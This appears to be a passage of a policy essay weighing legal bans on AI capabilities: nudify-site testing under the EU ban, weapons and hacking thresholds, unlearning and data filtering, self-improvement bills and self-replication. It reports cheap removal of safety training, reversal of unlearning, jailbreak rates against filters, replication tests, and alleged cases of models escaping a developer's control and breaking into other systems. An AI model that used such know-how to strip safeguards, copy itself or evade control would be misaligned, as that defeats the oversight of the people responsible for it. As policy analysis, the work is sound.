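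### The first day of the ban

On the morning of 2 December, nine of the ten most visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to an investigation by Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz. Mantzarlis (2026) reported the figure in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, published at Indicator, an outlet that investigates digital deception. The figure soon appeared in press reports across Europe.

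Later accounts differ on its origin. Grüne credits both Indicator and Agora, the think tank that published Shultz's earlier research on MEPs. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes the finding to research that Green MEPs commissioned from Agora. All appear to describe one investigation, so they don't independently confirm the finding. The Greens had campaigned for the ban and wanted faster enforcement, but anyone can check the finding by seeing whether the websites load.

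The analytics company Similarweb estimates that the sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the woman in the picture without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites seemed to respond to the law mainly with pop-up warnings and boxes in which users confirm that they have consent.

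The investigation does not quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban covers only identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. The researchers chose such a picture to avoid using a real person's photo without permission, which could have made their own test a breach. Evaluators who check for child sexual abuse material have more explicit protection, because recital 13 allows legitimate testing where national law recognises a defence for it.

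Testers cannot tell from an image alone whether it is legal, because the same picture can be legal if the person in it agreed and illegal if not. They also have to examine how the site establishes who is in a photo and whether that person agreed. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or giving testers legal protection to use real photos that people have donated. With a donated photo, a tester could check whether a site asks for any evidence of consent beyond a ticked box.

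Still, a site that accepts a ticked box as proof of consent is very unlikely to meet the standard in recital 12. The operators also had more than four months to prepare after the regulation entered into force in late July. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but at least one operator may already have reacted, as NewsIreland.EU reported that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down.

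Mantzarlis found that the websites still relied on much larger companies, such as Cloudflare and Google, to operate, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent users' photos to a model that they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for the companies that host such sites, process their payments and register their domain names. They also want the ban to cover "gateway" pages, which are pages about a particular person that direct visitors to a nudify tool. The current wording probably doesn't cover these pages, because a page that only links to an AI system does not supply one.

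## Help with weapons and hacking: can one capability be taken out of a model?

AI developers rely on safeguards to keep their models from helping with weapons and hacking, much as the European ban lets them do for sexual images. They test their major models for these capabilities, and when they find one, they usually release the model with filters or restricted access. A law that banned the capabilities themselves would go further, requiring developers to remove them without ruining the rest of the model.

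### How developers define a dangerous capability

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit of 2024. Each framework describes which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. Most cover two to four risk areas, usually including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels the company uses to rate how much a model could help with chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the model to the public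 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has similar levels, called "high" and "critical". A model reaches the high level for cyberattacks if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious flaws by itself. OpenAI may release a model at that level once it has adequate safeguards.

The weapons definitions depend on uplift, so they need a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools that people had in 2021. A company that used current tools as its baseline would find less uplift each year as rival models improved, and could conclude that its own unchanged model had become safer.

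Testers measure uplift, or how much a model helps people do a task, by giving some people the model and others only the internet. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, so it applied them.

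A trial in a real laboratory had a different result. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 novices in summer 2025 and gave them eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks resembling work with viruses. About 5 percent of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

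So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Still, it suggests that a better plan on paper doesn't necessarily lead to success in the lab. A legislator who bans "meaningful uplift" would have to specify which of these tests counts.

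### How few thresholds have numbers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median company scored 18 percent. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less on quantitative capability thresholds. Most companies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful.

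The companies were no more precise about safeguards. None gave a figure such as the maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Eight scored 25 percent or less for a clear commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short, and the top four scored 50 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also let each company consider competitors' practices when deciding whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

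xAI shows how easily a company can drop a precise threshold. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattack. The final framework, published the following month, left them out. It did include a figure for harm, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but that has the same weakness as an AGI ban defined by its outcome.

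SaferAI's scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a vague document scores badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the finding that matters most for a ban is whether a framework contains a number, and anyone can check that.

Companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among its changes. Some revision is sensible when the science is this young, but a prohibition would be strange if the company subject to it could change what it prohibits.

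Numerical limits can quickly become outdated, because models can go from failing a test to passing it within months. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a test of long cyberattack scenarios at the end of 2025. The leading closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since done so too. If a legislator had set a limit in 2025 using an easier test, nearly every new model would probably exceed it now.

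### What the law does with these thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must explain how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law names expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons as one cause, but each developer chooses its own thresholds. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which makes vague commitments safer for companies than precise ones. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

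New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The revised law drops the prohibition and requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

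The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives a regulator more influence. Signatories must define measurable risk levels based on what their models can do and decide which levels they will accept. They send this framework to the AI Office and should not release a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. That resembles a conditional ban, but companies take safeguards into account when they judge the risk.

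All three laws therefore regulate how developers manage a capability. A legislator who wanted to ban the capability itself would need to know whether developers can remove it.

### Refusals, unlearning and filtered data

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. It then trains on more selective material that shapes its skills and behaviour. Developers can try to deal with a dangerous capability at either stage.

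*Refusal training*, which comes late in a model's development, rewards the model for declining dangerous requests but leaves its knowledge in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews several experiments in removing refusals. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a large Meta model for less than $200 of computing. Further training, even on harmless material, can also weaken refusals.

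A company that keeps its model's parameters private can add separate filters that check requests and answers, though these help only while the company hosts the model itself. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that such filters cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point, but running the model took about a quarter more computing power.

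*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model further to make its internal processing of dangerous topics useless while leaving its processing of other topics unchanged. Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a small open model. Its score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64 percent to 31 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by only one point. But the model also lost much of what it knew about the neighbouring subjects of ordinary virology and computer security.

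The method had not really removed the knowledge. Later that year, Łucki and colleagues brought most of it back with a very small amount of further training on material unrelated to the dangerous topic. A regulator who had tested the model only as the developer supplied it would have concluded that the method worked.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues found a more durable way to remove a capability. They took a model that had been through unlearning and trained a new one from scratch to imitate its answers. The new model learned the abilities that showed in those answers but little of what unlearning had only hidden, so the removal held up much better. This took 60 to 80 percent as much computing as training a new model on clean data, which would be very expensive for a leading developer.

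*Data filtering* avoids the problem by removing dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of about 7 billion parameters, some of them on data without documents relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about such threats and no measurably worse on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed for training. When the team then trained the models on the missing material, the filtered ones withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

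Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a finer filter, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and fragments rather than whole documents, which did less damage to related knowledge such as general biology. The method also became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ban a narrow subject, although their largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems.

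Other results are less impressive. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data, but this removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. Results depend on how much dangerous text the filter misses and how much the model can work out without it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and better filtering software won't change that. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find, within seconds, information its developer had filtered out. For a ban to work, regulators would have to test both the model and the whole system, including its tools and data connections.

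Removal lasts longest when the missing material is hard to find. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, left out human viruses, but many of their genomes are public. Another team trained the published model further on some of those genomes and restored part of the missing ability. In general, refusals are easy to remove, most unlearning is shallow, and filtered knowledge stays out until someone with the right data and enough computing power trains it back in.

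Testers can try to restore a capability that was removed from an open-weight model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered some dangerous material from their training data, then trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "high" threshold. This test is much more demanding than the EU's image ban seems to allow. It suits dangers where a single skilled attacker could do great harm, but it can't prove that a stronger attacker would fail.

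### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative example so far of a company trying to remove a capability from a leading model came from Moonshot in October 2026. The company noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises used in *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

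It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts per task to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in widely used software. Constantin reported the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), along with Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
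| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. Moonshot can fairly point out that they doubled the share of tasks it fails, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still solves about four out of five. If a law had set the limit at K3's level, the released model would have been far over it.

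The cuts did not obviously harm the model's other skills. The released version scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. To measure any harm, Moonshot would have to compare the two versions of its model on ordinary programming as well.

The effect may have been modest partly because Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering from the beginning might have removed more, but it would have required retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters from scratch.

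Another reason is that hacking depends heavily on general skill. Irregular compared K3 with the best closed models and found that K3 trailed them less in basic security knowledge than in reliability over long tasks and the ability to recover from setbacks. Developers want those last two qualities in any software agent, and Moonshot's extra training was meant to improve them. Removing security lessons from such a model would probably leave much of the skill that hacking requires.

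Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), but it did not aim for a low level of capability. By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's model already did better on the test. But a limit based on what others have released rises whenever one of them releases a stronger model. If every developer followed the same rule and stayed just behind the leader, open models would still become steadily more dangerous.

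Government tests have since given a better idea of what remained. In July, CAISI, the American government's testing centre, scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent on a separate test of writing attacks, higher than any open-weight model available in June. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks that take many steps to break into. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new networks, although neither completed the hardest. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

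Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June only to a small group of approved organisations. Five months later, anyone could download a model that performed similarly on these tests, even though its developer had tried to make it worse at hacking.

### Fable and Mythos: one model, two kinds of access

Anthropic leaves the capability in and controls who can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced this arrangement in June. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone, but when its filters detect a request in certain risky areas, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it to selected companies that defend networks or run infrastructure.

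The newest versions keep the split. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The arrangement resembles the select agent program, which lets vetted laboratories hold anthrax even though it is dangerous. But Anthropic, rather than a government, decides who qualifies for Mythos.

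A strict capability ban would make both Fable and Mythos illegal, because a tester with full access would find the same skills in each. Under a rule like the EU's image ban, Fable could be legal if its filters were reliable enough, and the legality of Mythos would depend on how carefully Anthropic checks its customers.

The safeguards also block some legitimate work. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Biologists seem to have had more trouble than the average user. In August the company reduced its biology blocks by about 85 percent to cut false alarms (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), but it continued to block fields such as virology and toxicology. The September version still blocked some harmless security work because the model had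 become better at hacking and Anthropic wanted a wider margin of safety.

Anthropic could correct its mistake within two months because the knowledge was still in the model. If it had filtered too much biology out of the training data, it would have had to train the model on the subject again or leave scientists with a worse tool. It can also tighten the filters on the model's use when someone finds a way around them. This flexibility lasts only while Anthropic controls the parameters. A thief who copied them would get the equivalent of Mythos or something less restricted, whereas stealing a model trained on properly filtered data would not provide the dangerous knowledge.

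Toh and Jain would make this kind of arrangement public policy. They separate how capable a system may become from who may use it, and propose three tiers of access, administered by independent bodies. Models for learning could be open to all, while the most capable would be available only to identified users and never as a download. They accept that open weights help researchers, smaller companies and speakers of neglected languages. But they argue that the strongest models should be treated differently because testing a published model reveals little about the modified copies that follow, and no one can withdraw those copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this argument, but a national rule would not stop people from downloading models that other countries allow.

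### Whether harmful skill can be separated from useful skill

A capability is *dual-use* if people need it for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Some security researchers doubt that anyone can separate offence from defence, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including programs that nobody has reviewed for years. Removing a model's ability to find flaws would hurt those organisations, while well-funded attackers could use another model.

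Anthropic and the Chinese government have both tried to separate hacking skills by risk instead of banning them all. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for flaws but blocks riskier requests. China's draft export controls, proposed in October, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Treating the discovery of flaws more leniently seems sensible, since a person can repair a flaw without attacking anyone. But defenders also write test attacks to find out which flaws are serious and whether a repair has worked, so this approach restricts some of them too, which is part of the reason Mythos exists.

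The case for separation is stronger in biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge is particular facts and methods found in specialised literature, and the filtering experiments suggest that a model can lack these and still be good at programming, history or even most of biology. A very capable model might use general science to work out some of what is missing, and nobody has published a convincing test of this at the scale of today's leading models. But the model would still have to fill the gaps correctly, and a novice could not tell whether it had.

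Even a perfect filter would hinder legitimate science, because researchers developing vaccines need to understand how viruses cause disease. They could use an unfiltered model under controlled access while the public used a filtered one. A rule allowing this would be narrower and easier to defend than one banning the knowledge from every model, and it would give open-weight developers a way to comply.

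For biological weapons, a regulator could require developers to filter specified material from open-weight models and to test the models after determined attempts to put it back. There is no comparable body of hacking material to remove. Moonshot removed the material it could identify, and the model it released was still one of the most capable at hacking that anyone can download. A limit on hacking ability low enough to exclude that model would probably also exclude every leading coding model.

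## Self-improvement and self-replication

A model that can write good software can also help build AI, since AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments. A developer could hardly remove that skill without ruining the model's ability to program, so legislators have mostly tried to restrict the use of AI to build AI rather than the skill itself. Their main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build better ones in turn, perhaps faster than people can test them.

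Lists of red lines often include self-replication alongside self-improvement. A model replicates itself when it copies itself to another computer and starts running there. Self-replication is much easier to define than self-improvement, because whether a copy exists is a yes-or-no question.

### Bills in Washington and Sacramento

In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave CNBC a summary of a planned bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves. It would also ban any model that, without human involvement, changes its core objectives or the controls that contain it or shut it down. Both bans would last until the government sets up safeguards and a new agency gives its approval.

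The proposal combines a temporary trait ban with a permanent licensing scheme. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, concentrating on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to the agency. Employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, logging or shutdown switches, or for knowingly deploying a system without authorisation.

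Khanna had not introduced the bill when CNBC reported on it, and he does not appear to have published its text since. Any bill introduced now would lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so he would have to reintroduce it in the next one. The summary does not define recursive self-improvement.

Some of its other prohibitions are easier to check than others. Containment and shutdown controls are usually software outside the model, so an auditor can check the logs to see whether the model altered them. Changes to a model's "core objectives" are harder to check because those objectives result from training and aren't written in any file, and almost any further training might change them a little.

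On 7 December, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, sponsored by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

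A third proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would measure the activity without banning it. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced the bill, which would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, track how well AI systems do AI research by themselves. CAISI's evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of work completed without human review, according to Whitesides' office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

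### What might count as self-improvement

Self-improvement, taken literally, means that a model changes its own parameters. Something close to this happens in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at a task determine how its parameters change. In some versions the model also grades those attempts. A ban would cover most leading models if it applied to any model whose output helps to change its own parameters, but it might cover nothing that companies currently sell if it applied only to models that decide to retrain themselves and then do it.

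A model can also improve the tools that engineers use to build its successor. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent, and people had chosen the problem for AlphaEvolve to work on.

In the broadest sense of self-improvement, a company improves itself. Its researchers use current models to build the next ones, and each generation does more of the work. No model changes its own parameters. Supporters of a ban worry most about this form of self-improvement, which is already partly under way at the leading companies.

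### How far automation has gone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks unaided. In October, they completed 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only a quarter of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

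Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and presumably keep many that they expect it to fail. The 46 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

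Models did much worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On this evidence, AI does a large and growing share of the research, but people still decide most of what is worth doing.

### Approval, labour, speed or computing power

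Legislators could forbid any improvement that no human has approved, as the Beijing red line does. OpenAI would currently comply, because its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to its post *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An inspector could easily check for a signature, but a manager could authorise a year of automated research with just one, making approval a formality like the ticked box that a nudify site accepts as consent. The rule would be stronger if a named person had to approve each large training run after seeing test results, though it still would not limit how fast the runs follow one another.

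A limit on AI's share of research labour addresses the worry about automation more directly, but the share would differ for the same laboratory depending on whether regulators counted finished tasks, lines of code or hours saved. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 a day. AI might already do a large share of the work at OpenAI if the share is measured by spending, but it would do very little if the measure were decisions about what to study.

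A limit on the rate of progress avoids the question of who did what. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar limit, an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, and the company's experience suggests how a legal limit might work. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it put the figure at just under two. The company suspected that this was an overestimate but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

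METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

More data did not settle the matter. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal records. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways. Both ranges include values above and below two, so if a company were accused of breaking a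 limit of two, the defence and the prosecution could each cite a respectable analysis.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. A law would have to specify whether it limits total progress, which also depends on hiring and new chips, or only the part that AI causes, which nobody can measure directly.

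Outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but a regulator enforcing a speed limit would need the right to see everything.

Becker's cap uses computing power as a proxy for self-improvement. Companies already record which jobs run on their chips, so their total computing power is easy to measure. Identifying which jobs count as self-improvement is harder, because training a better coding model for customers also produces a better tool for building the next model. Since the cap applies to a share of computing power, a company that doubled its total could also double the amount it used for self-improvement without breaking the law.

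The waiting period in the same bill looks more promising. An auditor would need to know only when a model finished training and when the company first used it to train another. The delay would slow the cycle of improvement and give testers time to examine each model. Developers could avoid it by releasing many small updates, so the law would have to define what counts as a new model. That is a much narrower problem than defining self-improvement.

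### The specification problem

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about limits of this kind. Of the 182 people invited, 25 were interviewed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

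The participants nevertheless split over red lines, and even those in favour saw problems with them. The interviewers had defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a "big response" from developers or governments, which is looser than a ban. Asking about a strict ban might have divided the participants further.

The most basic objection, the *specification problem*, was that precise thresholds tend to diverge from the danger they stand for. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well but doesn't specify anything an inspector can measure. Inspectors could easily measure a benchmark score instead, but the score may have little to do with the danger.

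Several participants proposed watching time horizons, for example, and one wondered when models would reach 40 hours. If a legislator had adopted that figure as a limit in 2025, public models would now be about two months from reaching it at the pace METR reports. They could cross it and still be unable to run the process by themselves because they are poor at deciding what to research.

The measurement is also too uncertain for a fixed limit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error of plausible size could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model measured at 27 hours could have a true horizon of 12 hours or 62. Trends in this field seem easier to establish than levels, which favours rules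 about the speed of progress, although the Anthropic dispute shows that speed is also hard to establish.

Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a limit. One company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and others thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Some worried that a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

Almost all of them favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. If they are right, the public will not see these systems, and a rule that applies only when a company releases a model will not cover them. The Whitesides bill follows their advice most closely.

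The sample was small, and the interviewers found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the split is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The interviews also took place just before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so some participants who thought a limit premature may have since changed their minds.

One participant predicted that AI would pass whatever threshold people chose and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". His prediction has held up so far. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though the models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold.

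### The case for a rough line

Supporters of an early limit can accept nearly all of this. They argue that setting too strict a limit is a much less serious mistake than setting one too late. An overly strict limit delays some research until legislators relax it. If they wait too long, AI may already be improving faster than any legislature can respond, and the chance to set a limit may be gone. Mowshowitz estimates that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and Congress rarely passes a major law that quickly.

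Some developers share the concern. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that models might soon be able to develop themselves without human involvement, and said the industry needed a "brake pedal" (Isidore, 2026, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*).

A crude rule also has the advantage that companies find it harder to argue with than expert judgement. One former company researcher in the interviews called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Keep the Future Human, a website advocating limits on advanced AI, similarly argues that rival countries need hard, unambiguous limits to be sure nobody is cheating. It recommends limits on computing power because chips are easier to control than software.

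The 14-day rule on human embryos is an encouraging precedent, but for most of its history it restricted almost nobody. A limit on automated AI research would immediately affect the richest AI companies, and they would have strong reasons to fight over its wording.

The argument for acting early is convincing, but it supports some imprecise rules better than others. Requiring a waiting period or a signed approval for each large training run would be crude but enforceable. A criminal ban on "recursive self-improvement" that didn't define the term would leave engineers guessing whether work on AlphaEvolve was a crime. Khanna's proposed agency could define the term later, but until then companies would probably follow whatever interpretation suited them.

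### Self-replication as a discrete act

Testers can put a model on one computer, give it access to a second, and check whether a working copy appears there. They can recognise replication this way without an index or a confidence interval.

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether two open-weight models could replicate themselves. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer where the model's files were stored, and told it to replicate itself. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The researchers announced that AI had crossed a red line, but the experiment mainly showed that the models could copy files and start a program, since the files were unprotected and the models were following instructions.

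A model trying to spread in the real world would have to do much more. In 2025, Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute divided the problem into four parts: getting money and computing power, obtaining the model's parameters, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. Their test, RepliBench, contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. It could rent servers and steal parameters with only simple protection. The tested models struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies, and the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating by itself.

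By the end of 2025, the institute reported that success rates in its replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. It still thought a real attempt would probably fail. Models have since become far better at hacking and at long tasks, so these results are best treated as a minimum.

Recent accidents suggest that the barriers are weaker than developers assumed. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor tests of its models over the summer. According to Bonta, experimental versions escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face and other systems. Focal News reports that the company has since admitted to 79 more cases in which it lost control of a model or a model reached outside networks. These reports don't mention a model copying its own parameters, but a model that can break into another company's computers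 can already do one of the harder parts of self-replication.

Even a discrete act like self-replication needs to be defined, because some copying is routine. Companies install the same model on thousands of servers, and an agent may do that work for them. Agents also routinely start copies of themselves to divide up a task. A workable rule would therefore forbid a system from copying its parameters, or running a copy, anywhere its operator has not authorised. Legislators would have to decide separately whether the rule covers a model that trains a smaller one to imitate it, since this does not copy the model's parameters.

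A rule of this kind governs what a system does. Banning the ability to self-replicate would make much less sense, because any competent coding agent can copy a file, and a developer could not remove that skill without making the agent useless. Whether a model can replicate depends largely on how well its developer protects the parameters, and a regulator can inspect those protections.

The European Union already requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the most capable models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The EU's guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an example, which covers both theft and a model sending out its own parameters. Turning this reporting duty into a prohibition would require little new drafting.

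Open-weight models are the exception, because their parameters are public. An agent running on Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have to steal anything to copy itself. It could just download the files and find somewhere to run them. The model normally needs more than a terabyte of memory, so most stolen laptops could not run it. Companies that rent out large servers are therefore in the best position to stop the agent from copying itself, by checking who their customers are.

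## Deception and resistance to shutdown

Deception, like self-replication, is easier to forbid as conduct than as an ability. Removing the ability would also stop a model from writing fiction, bluffing at poker or playing a dishonest supplier in a training exercise. A workable rule therefore has to address how often a model deceives particular people in particular conditions.

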